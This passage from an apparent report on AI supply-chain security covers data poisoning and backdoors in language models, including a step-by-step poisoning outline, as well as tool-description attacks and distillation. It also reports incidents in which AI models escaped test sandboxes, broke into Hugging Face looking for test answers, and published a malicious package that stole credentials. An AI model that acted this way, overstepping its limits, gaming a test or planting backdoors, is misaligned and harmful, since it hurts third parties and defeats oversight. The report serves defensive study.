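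Defenders can also add randomness deliberately. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves at least how much an attacker would have to alter the image to change that output.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original image. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the whole cloud shifts, but most of it still overlaps the old one. Only a limited share of the votes can change, however cleverly the attacker chooses the direction. If $p_A$ is the winning label's share of the votes, $p_B$ is the runner-up's, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change smaller than $R$ can alter the result:

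$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, on a scale where each brightness value runs from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "school bus" while 10% get "ostrich". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, so

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$$

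On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave the right answer with a guarantee up to a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the images. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by one brightness step out of 255 would move the image a distance of 1.52, which is well beyond that guarantee, and nobody would see the difference. The software also estimates each answer's share from a limited number of noisy copies of the image, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

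The noise helps here because the software takes a vote over many draws, which makes the final answer stable. Sampling one token at a time gives no such protection. A single draw may block an attack by chance, but the same attack may succeed on another try.

Removing randomness would make faults easier to reproduce and repairs easier to confirm, but most of the faults would remain. Suppose an assistant always gives the same response to the same text, and one in every 1,000 wordings of a hostile paragraph makes it leak a contract. An attacker would gain nothing by resending a wording that had failed, but one who sent 1,000 different wordings, chosen at random, would still have a 63% chance that at least one would work. Any wording that worked would then work every time under the same conditions.

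## What is inherited from other people's data and models?

Even if the company had built its own model, it would have to deal with more possible inputs than it could test, opaque workings and random outputs. Because it downloaded a base model, it also inherits whatever came from the model's makers, their data sources and anyone who tampered with the model or the data.

### From web page to assistant

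A crawler collected the web pages used to train the model, and software extracted their text and discarded pages that looked like spam. A developer pre-trained the model on the remaining text, fine-tuned it to hold conversations and published the weights. Somebody else may then have compressed the model, merged it with another or distilled it, which means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The company downloaded one of these versions and fine-tuned it on its own old emails.

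| Stage | Who could alter it | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page, post a comment or buy a lapsed web address | Usually nothing |
| Training set | People who collect, filter or label the data | Whether its copy matches the published one, if the data is public |
| Base model | The developer's staff, or an intruder on the training machines | The publisher's signature, and how the model behaves in tests |
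| Compressed, merged or distilled copy | Whoever uploads it | Whether repeating the compression gives the same file, but not whether repeating the distillation does |
| Fine-tuned version | The company's staff, and everyone whose emails it used | All of the fine-tuning data, and the model's behaviour before and after |

The NCSC points out that whoever creates, processes or labels training data directly influences the model's behaviour. Even the supplier has a little influence here, because its messages are among the old emails.

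It is hard to trace the data and models that an AI model was built from. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* explains that nobody can reconstruct a training history that the developer didn't record, and that a merged model has several parents. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Nobody could list all the other image generators derived from the dataset.

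### How poisoning works

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor through the web would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, and a behaviour, such as writing gibberish.
2. The attacker writes documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger, and puts them where a crawler will find them.
3. Some of the documents get past the developer's filters and into the training set.
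4. When the training program reaches one, the model gives a low probability to the text after the trigger. The program treats this as an error and adjusts the weights to make that text more likely. Each further poisoned document strengthens the link.
5. Almost no other document contains the trigger, so the rest of the training does little to weaken the link.
6. After the model's release, the attacker puts the trigger into an input.

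Research on poisoning long assumed that an attacker could manage the second and third steps. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how one could. Many large image datasets were then lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded the images separately. Some addresses were on expired domains, so anyone could buy one of those domains and replace its images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten popular datasets.

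Attacking Wikipedia required another method. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site, which copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit after a volunteer had removed it from the live page.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but its case study does not name the victims or the datasets.

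### Do larger models need more poison?

Developers train larger models on more text, so the largest models would be the hardest to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed a share of 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the standard set-up, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

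To see whether the trigger made a model write gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

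This is strong evidence that extra clean data does not dilute a simple backdoor, at least in models with up to 13 billion weights. But writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and the leading models are much larger. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors from pre-training would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

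An attacker also has to get the 250 documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted under web pages. They scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of injected comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that one open-source developer uses. The chance that a page chosen at random carries the attacker's comment into the training set is therefore

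$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,000 would have a comment section. A program could do this, but Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, many of which may block automated comments, so the true number may be higher. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

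### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change the script at any time.

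One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so the attacker would not need to send the agent anything. The researchers tried each task 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the model produced the malicious command at least once. After all the clean training, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of tasks with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the models performed no differently from clean ones on tests of ability.

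The format of the poison mattered a great deal. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software update. Sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule reached only 3.2%, although they looked more like the agent's eventual work.

Another trigger, a string of rare characters hidden in text the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of tasks with the largest model. In a single run, cutting the poisoned documents from 500,000 to 2,500 lowered that trigger's success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. A backdoor that controls an agent and survives later training may therefore need far more than 250 documents, at least in models this small.

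Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend with size. They poisoned models to favour one brand over another, for example Citroën over Renault. After fine-tuning on clean data, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that clean training could suppress a backdoor. They poisoned 2% (about 90) of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The resulting model complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then reduced that rate to almost zero.

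The difference may lie in what the clean training covered. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data trained the model to refuse harmful requests, the behavior the backdoor undermined. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but it had little to do with file paths and commands, and their backdoor's success rate hardly changed. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, fine-tuning on old emails would be a poor way to remove a backdoor from the company's base model.

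Clean preference training may also fail to remove a backdoor completely. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the refusal examples and the preference data, the backdoor came back. In one version of the training process, the two kinds of poison worked only in combination. A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both are harmless.

### What a student model learns

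A backdoor can pass from teacher to student only through the teacher's answers or token probabilities, because the student does not copy the teacher's weights. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored teachers using clean instructions that rarely contained the triggers, so the students had almost nothing to learn the backdoors from. One teacher gave harmful answers to 93.3% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 2.0% for its student, and no student exceeded 6%.

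An attacker who expects a model to be distilled can make a backdoor more likely to pass to the student. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from several words that are common in popular instruction sets but rarely occur together. Each word alone slightly raised the teacher's probability of a harmful answer. This was rarely enough to show in the teacher's responses, but the student learned from the probabilities. The attack succeeded on up to about 60% of harmful requests to the student.

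A student can also learn a backdoor from poisoned examples without a teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teachers to refuse any request that ended in the letters "tq", then distilled them into students using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They trained other students without a teacher on the same prompts, with refusals for the 150 and human-written answers for the rest. The Llama and Gemma students trained this way still refused 87% to 93% of requests with the trigger. The smallest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, refused about 10% without a teacher and 95% with one.

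A student may also respond to different inputs than its teacher. The Qwen teachers refused 99% of requests that ended in other pairs of stray letters, while their students refused 44%. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing the teacher and the student on the same inputs, because auditors who tested only the teacher would misjudge the student.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything except numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the remaining outputs, it named the same animal as its favourite more often, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

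Shared starting weights offer a partial explanation. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. The student can pick up other traits of the teacher as a result.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. They found it only with low-rank fine-tuning, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the model, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. They fine-tuned one model, with its usual standing instructions, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with those instructions, but in only 12.9% without them. *Subliminal Learning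 Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found subliminal learning only under low-rank training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights, and a much weaker effect between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and design. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's preferred animal more strongly than every student in the control group did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

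Inherited traits can be more harmful than a favourite animal. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students scored higher on a science test after learning only from number sequences produced by a teacher trained on the test's questions. Developers therefore cannot rule out an inherited trait by reading the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven new tasks and proposes a way to detect and block it without knowing the trait in advance. The effect is also so sensitive to the training set-up that an attacker who doesn't control the set-up could hardly rely on it.

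### What a signature proves

The company can check that it received the file the publisher intended to send. The publisher computes a hash from the weights, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. The publisher then signs the hash, and the company checks the signature.

This would stop some attacks. The NCSC describes researchers who altered a language model to produce false statements and uploaded it to a public hub disguised as a clean copy of a popular model. They could not have forged the real publisher's signature. But poisoned web pages corrupt a model during training, before the publisher signs it. An honest publisher who doesn't know the model has a backdoor will sign it, and the signature will be valid. The Australian guidance gives the same warning about datasets, because a hash or signature cannot be used to detect changes made before publication.

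For some ordinary software, an independent engineer can also recompile the source code and compare the hash of the result with the published one. Training rarely repeats exactly, partly because of the rounding effects that also make outputs vary, so two honest runs usually produce different weights and different hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that a mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering. It suggests repeating the steps that do give identical results, such as compression, and keeping signed records of how the training was done. However, an attacker who controls the training computers can produce a backdoored model with valid records.

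### When many systems share a parent

Experiments partly support the NCSC's warning about attacks developed on a related model. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work significantly better on a fine-tuned model if they were developed on its parent model than if they were developed on an unrelated one. But *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that images that defeat a base model's safeguards often fail once a developer has fine-tuned all of its weights. The paper's own method gets around this by searching for images that work on many slightly altered copies of the base model.

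Models with a common origin can also make the same mistakes without an attacker. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had agents answer forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that used the same model. If $N$ forecasters have errors with correlation $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

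independent ones. For ten agents, this is $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.68)$, or about 1.4. A company that asks ten copies of one model to check each other's work therefore gains little over asking one.

Measuring correlation between different models is harder. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the result depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave. For example, two unrelated models will both fail a very hard question, and a researcher who ignores the question's difficulty will count this as a sign of shared origins.

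Correlated failures matter for security because they change the range of possible outcomes, even when the expected number of failures stays the same. Suppose that 200 firms each have a 1% chance this year of a serious failure caused by their AI model. The expected number of failures is $200 \times 0.01 = 2$, whether each firm has its own independent model or all of them share one that either fails everywhere or nowhere. With the shared model, however, there is a 1% chance that all 200 firms have a failure, which is practically impossible with independent models.

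| | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 0.004% | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 fail | $10^{-400}$ | 1% |

If every failure cost the same, the expected total loss would also be the same in both columns. But 200 simultaneous failures could cost more than 200 separate ones, because the firms would compete for the same few investigators and could not take over each other's work. A shared model is also a more attractive target because one successful attack gives access to 200 firms, so the chance of failure may rise above 1%. Real firms fall between the two columns because they fine-tune their models differently and connect them to different tools.

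Sharing also makes repairs more efficient. If the publisher of the shared model halves its chance of failure, the expected number of failures falls from 2 to 1, and the chance that all 200 firms fail together falls to 0.5%. With separate models, 200 developers would have to do that work. Carlini and colleagues, for example, responded to their own attack with upstream repairs. They supplied patches that let the most popular tool for downloading web-scale datasets check hashes, and six of the ten datasets adopted the checks they had recommended.

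A fix to an upstream model doesn't automatically reach everyone who uses it. The provider of an online model can replace it for all customers at once, but a company that has downloaded the weights keeps the old version until it installs a new one. It must then repeat any fine-tuning, because an add-on trained for one version of a base model may not work properly with another. The publisher may also be unable to warn everyone affected, because nobody has a complete record of which models were built from which.

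## What is inherited from code, tools and services?

A model needs ordinary software to load its weights, feed it text and act on its output. The company in the running example wrote its own wrapper but took nearly everything else from other people, including the library that opens the model file, the program that runs the model and the tools the assistant uses. Any of these parts can contain a flaw or receive a malicious update.

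### Model files that run code

For years, most people who shared models saved them in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and some of those instructions can call functions chosen by whoever made the file. A malicious model file can therefore run an attacker's program as soon as somebody opens it. Even employees who avoid running unknown programs might open one of these files because it looks like data.

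*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied the security problems that developers report on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Hugging Face, a public hub for models and datasets. A sample of 753 posts contained 85 reports of files that were unsafe to load in this way. On one model's page, developers repeatedly warned that pickle is "inherently insecure".

The main alternative, a format called safetensors, removes the instructions. The file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers, which the loading program only copies into memory. Converting an old pickle file requires opening it first, preferably on an isolated machine. A model stored in safetensors can still be unsafe, because its weights may contain a backdoor, and some models come with their own Python code that users also have to run.

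### The break-in at Hugging Face

Datasets can carry code too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reports that an AI agent broke into the company's internal systems. It got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two features of the software that processes uploads, both of which could run code that came with a dataset. The agent then collected credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend.

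Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with their usual refusals reduced and its misuse filters off. The test environment had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through another vendor's intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability in that program and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

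OpenAI had relied on the package intermediary to keep outsiders' code under control, and Hugging Face had relied on its dataset software to do the same. Neither weakness was a flaw in a model, and a human intruder could have exploited both.

The AI in this case was the attacker. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of its actions, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions took place from 9 to 13 July, at an average of one every 22 seconds. No person chose Hugging Face as a target. The models were trying to score well on a test, and nobody at Hugging Face could have known that the test made their company worth attacking.

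The damage was small compared with the access the agent gained. The only customer content it reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. It also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or published software, although the agent had reached the systems that manage the company's source code. An intruder who wanted to alter a popular model could have done much more harm, because other people's systems download models from the hub.

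The investigation exposed another dependency, on commercial model providers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with their leading models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish the victim from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves, though it does not regard the incident as an argument against safety filters.

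### A compromised gateway library

Many applications use models from several providers, each with its own request format. A gateway library translates between the formats so programmers can switch models without rewriting their code. It handles every request and usually needs an access key for every provider, which makes it an attractive place to hide malicious code. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, supports more than 100 models.

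On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python package registry. These versions searched each computer they ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the maintainers ran on their own code. Somebody had already compromised Trivy, and the attackers apparently used credentials stolen through it to publish their versions directly, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.

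Whether users received the malicious code depended largely on how they installed LiteLLM. Some had pinned it to an exact version and kept the old one, while others let their software fetch the latest version automatically. Many people had LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and tool plug-ins install it as a dependency. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the firm that first reported the attack to PyPI received the bad version through a plug-in for an AI code editor. The firm noticed only because a bug in the malware crashed the machine.

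PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It puts the time from upload to removal at two hours and 32 minutes, whereas LiteLLM's maintainers put it at about 40 minutes. The download count fits the longer period better. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions, so 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly twice the usual rate. Over the longer period, they are a little under half of normal installations, which is how PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned.

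Download counts can exceed the number of victims because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly. The larger estimates come from security vendors. TechRadar (2026) reports a claim by two of them, CloudSEK and Hudson Rock, that attackers harvested credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. But SOCRadar, which also sells security services, attributes exposure on this scale to a five-day campaign that began with Trivy and reached LiteLLM only in its final stage. One named victim is Mercor, an AI recruiting start-up. According to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, the attack exposed customer data and AI training information, and Meta stopped working with the firm.

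Attackers have stolen publishing credentials and slipped malware into popular packages for years, and nothing in this attack required a language model. The connection to AI was the target, a new library that held the keys to many services and had spread quickly into other people's tools.

### A malicious package from a model under test

In another incident on PyPI, the attacker was a model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic first described the case in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The model was attempting a hacking exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

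Inside the exercise, Claude found a fictional company's instructions for new programmers, which told them to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude wrote a malicious package and published it under that name on the real PyPI. This is close to slopsquatting, except that the name came from a document instead of a model's mistake. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package passed on the security company's credentials, and Claude used them to get into one of its databases.

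Anthropic had relied on Irregular's environment to isolate the exercise, and neither company had checked the connection carefully enough. The security company had apparently treated PyPI packages as safe to install. Better isolation on either side would have prevented or limited the damage, whatever the model did.

The model's own part is harder to judge. In July, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training, because the model had been told that everything was simulated and its written reasoning kept repeating this. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after a longer investigation in which researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. With clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but was not meaningfully less likely to continue,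 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased towards finishing the task.

In a simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. Anthropic also tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after a task. These monitors would have missed the original incident because they treated as true the model's claim that nothing was real.

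### Tools that a model chooses by reading about them

Programmers usually decide in advance which functions their software will call, but an agent reads descriptions of tools and chooses among them while it works. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which providers give each tool a name, a plain-language description and an input format.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, point out that the model reads these descriptions as trusted text. The paper, from a security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, presents the laboratory's own scanner. It names several attacks that work through descriptions:

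- In tool poisoning, the description contains instructions to the model. A calendar tool's description might tell the assistant to include the latest contract in every request.
- In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another. The calendar tool could affect where the assistant sends mail, even if the assistant never opens the calendar.
- In a rug pull, the provider changes a tool after people have approved it.

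The rug pull resembles a browser extension that turns malicious in an update, so Yang and colleagues go too far when they argue that traditional software has nothing like these attacks. Their claim fits shadowing better. In conventional software, a text description of one component does not normally affect how another one runs, so a reviewer who approves components one at a time can ignore the descriptions. With an agent, the reviewer has to consider all the descriptions together.

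Shared skills add to the problem. Badhe and colleagues describe how a new version of a skill can benefit from the trust that earlier versions earned, and how a skill's description can include made-up ratings or endorsements to get the model to choose it. They also warn that harmless skills can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the company installs one skill that summarises contracts and another that posts text to a public web page. Each works as described, but an assistant that uses one after the other can publish a confidential contract.

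Badhe and colleagues cite audits of public skill marketplaces in which up to a quarter of the skills had security-critical defects. Defects can be accidental, since a tool's code can have the same mistakes as any other program. An attacker may now be able to trigger those mistakes by sending an email, if the agent copies text from the email into its request to the tool.

### Servers, rented models and chips

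A company that runs its own model needs an inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests over a network. Yang and colleagues observe that individuals and small teams with little security expertise often set up this software, and that strangers can frequently reach it. If the server does not require a password, anyone who finds it can use the company's expensive hardware, copy its model or, with some products, run programs on the machine.

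Older security tools often miss servers that run AI models, partly because some of the software is too new to be in their databases. Scanners also usually check whether a version number falls in a range known to be vulnerable, such as 2.1 to 2.4, but the popular server llama.cpp uses build numbers like b7824. A scanner built for the usual format may miss a vulnerable copy or flag a safe one.

Tencent's scanner has more than 1,400 vulnerability rules for over 75 AI components, but the number of rules does not show how many servers are at risk. Nguyen and colleagues' study includes a developer discussion with a more direct figure. Users of ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows, unknowingly exposed more than 1,000 copies to the internet by starting it with an option that makes it accept outside connections. The figure does not show what share of all ComfyUI users this was,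 or how many of the exposed copies attackers found.

If the company rented a model from a provider, it would not have to run a server, but the model could change without notice, as GPT-4 did in the prime-number test. Nguyen and colleagues left commercial models out of one of their comparisons partly for this reason. Once the provider replaces the model, the company can no longer use its earlier tests to put an upper limit on the model's failure rate. Some providers let customers stay on a dated version for a while, but they can still change the filters around it. Those filters can matter as much as the model, as they did in Anthropic's coding tests.

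These changes also bring improvements, such as better resistance to prompt injection, which customers of a hosted model get without doing anything. A company that stays on a fixed version for the sake of its tests also keeps that version's known weaknesses.

Every model also depends on chips that occasionally make mistakes. Computers often store a weight as 16 binary digits, or bits. In one common format, some of the bits hold an exponent, much as scientific notation does, so the effect of a single wrong bit depends on its position:

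| Stored weight | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 0.5005 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 32,768 |

A flipped bit that changes one weight by 0.0005 will hardly affect a model with billions of weights, but one that makes a weight 65,536 times too large can ruin the model's output. Radiation and worn components flip bits by accident, and researchers have done it deliberately. Most data-centre memory corrects single wrong bits automatically, and the company can also compare a hash of the weights in memory with the hash of the original file. Neither check detects a processor that reads the right numbers and calculates the wrong result. In ordinary software, such an error often causes a crash or an obviously impossible value, while a model may write a different but equally fluent sentence.

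### What developers report

Nguyen and colleagues' study gives some idea of which of these problems developers encounter. A classifier picked out about 313,000 posts on security from more than two million on GitHub and Hugging Face. The researchers then read a sample of 753 of these posts and recorded each issue raised, often several per post.

| Where the issue arose | Examples | Times recorded | Share |
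|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Crashes, unsafe file loading, insecure settings | 945 | 62% |
| External tools and services | Outdated or malicious packages, excessive permissions | 339 | 22% |
| Model | Harmful output, prompt injection | 164 | 11% |
| Data | Leaked or corrupted data | 77 | 5% |

The first two rows, mostly conventional software problems, make up 84% of the total. That share is somewhat inflated, because 325 of the issues were incompatibilities, such as a program not recognising a file type, and many security engineers would call those ordinary bugs. Without them, the share is 80%.

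The counts also favour problems that developers can see. A crash or a virus warning leads somebody to write a post, but a backdoor in a model's weights gives no sign until an attacker uses it. The study is therefore a better measure of how developers spend their time than of what attackers could do. It also shows that developers get stuck on problems with models and data. The discussions contained 289 suggested remedies involving dependencies, security tools and access controls, but only 33 for the main model problems and six for data.

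Most of these problems never reach the official lists that security tools rely on. Only 320 of the 313,000 posts referred to an entry in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Many of the other posts did not describe a flaw that belongs in the catalogue. Still, a company that checks its software only against the catalogue will miss problems that developers are already discussing in public.

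Yang and colleagues reach a similar view from the attacker's side, calling the risks in AI infrastructure "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". Much of the extra danger comes from new software that people adopted before anyone had secured it. Early web applications had the same problem, which years of safer defaults and better scanners reduced, and AI servers and gateways can improve in the same way. Tool descriptions are a more lasting problem, because an agent can't choose a tool without being influenced by them.

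## Why does data concentrate in AI systems, and how does it leak?

Outside components give attackers more ways into the company's assistant. What they gain once inside depends on the data the company has gathered there, and people have good reasons to gather a lot of data in an AI system.

### What collects in one place

| Store | Why the company wants it | What a thief could get |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model learns more from more examples | Thousands of old emails |
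| Conversation logs | Developers use them to find and fix faults | Whatever employees typed or pasted |
| Retrieval index | One search covers every document | The company's files, already organised for searching |
| Agent memory | Employees don't have to repeat themselves | Notes on each person's projects and habits |
| Access tokens | The assistant can use mail and calendars without asking for passwords | The same access to those accounts |
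| Weights | The model can't run without them | The model, and any training data it can repeat |

Logs can be as sensitive as the documents. Google notes in its catalogue of AI risks that prompts can be much longer than web searches, such as when someone asks a model to rewrite an email. Applications may also log what their tools return, so the assistant's logs could hold copies of contracts from the index. RAND lists memory systems that store sensitive material as another common point of failure.

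A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the money spent on training it. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take about 19 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Google also doesn't consider the size a major obstacle. Someone who steals a secret model can use it for free, use its weights to compute attacks on it, and train it to stop refusing requests. The company's base model is already public, so a thief would want the fine-tuned version mainly for what it learned from the emails.

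### How an index loses file permissions

Each document on the company's file server has a list of people who may open it. Suppose there are 10,000 documents and 500 employees, and an average of 20 employees can open each document. That makes 200,000 pairs of an employee and a document they can open.

The program that builds the retrieval index has to read every document, so the company runs it from an account that can open them all. The program saves the text of each chunk along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. It does not save the documents' access lists unless someone designs it to. Without those lists, the search returns the chunks closest to a question, no matter who asked it. All 500 employees can now reach all 10,000 documents, which makes 5 million pairs of employee and document, 25 times as many as before.

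An AI system can leak secrets even without an attacker. An employee who asks it about plans for the Leeds office might get an answer based on a draft redundancy plan that only three directors could open.

The company can prevent this by storing the access list with each chunk and searching only the chunks that the user may read. It also has to keep the lists current. If a director removes someone's access to a document on Monday and the index copies permissions once a week, the assistant may keep using the document to answer that person's questions for days. Deleting a document causes a similar problem, because copies can remain in the logs and the agent's memory after the document is gone from the index.

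This fix doesn't work for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model uses the same weights for every user, and nobody can attach an access list to what it learned from one email. How much this matters depends on how much of its training data the model can repeat.

### Memorisation and extraction

A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having stored it. For example, any good model can complete "I look forward to hearing from", whether or not it has seen a particular email. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore define a passage as memorised if the model gives it a clearly higher probability than similar text the model cannot have seen. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised passage, and they call a passage extractable only if extraction is nearly certain to succeed within a realistic number of attempts.

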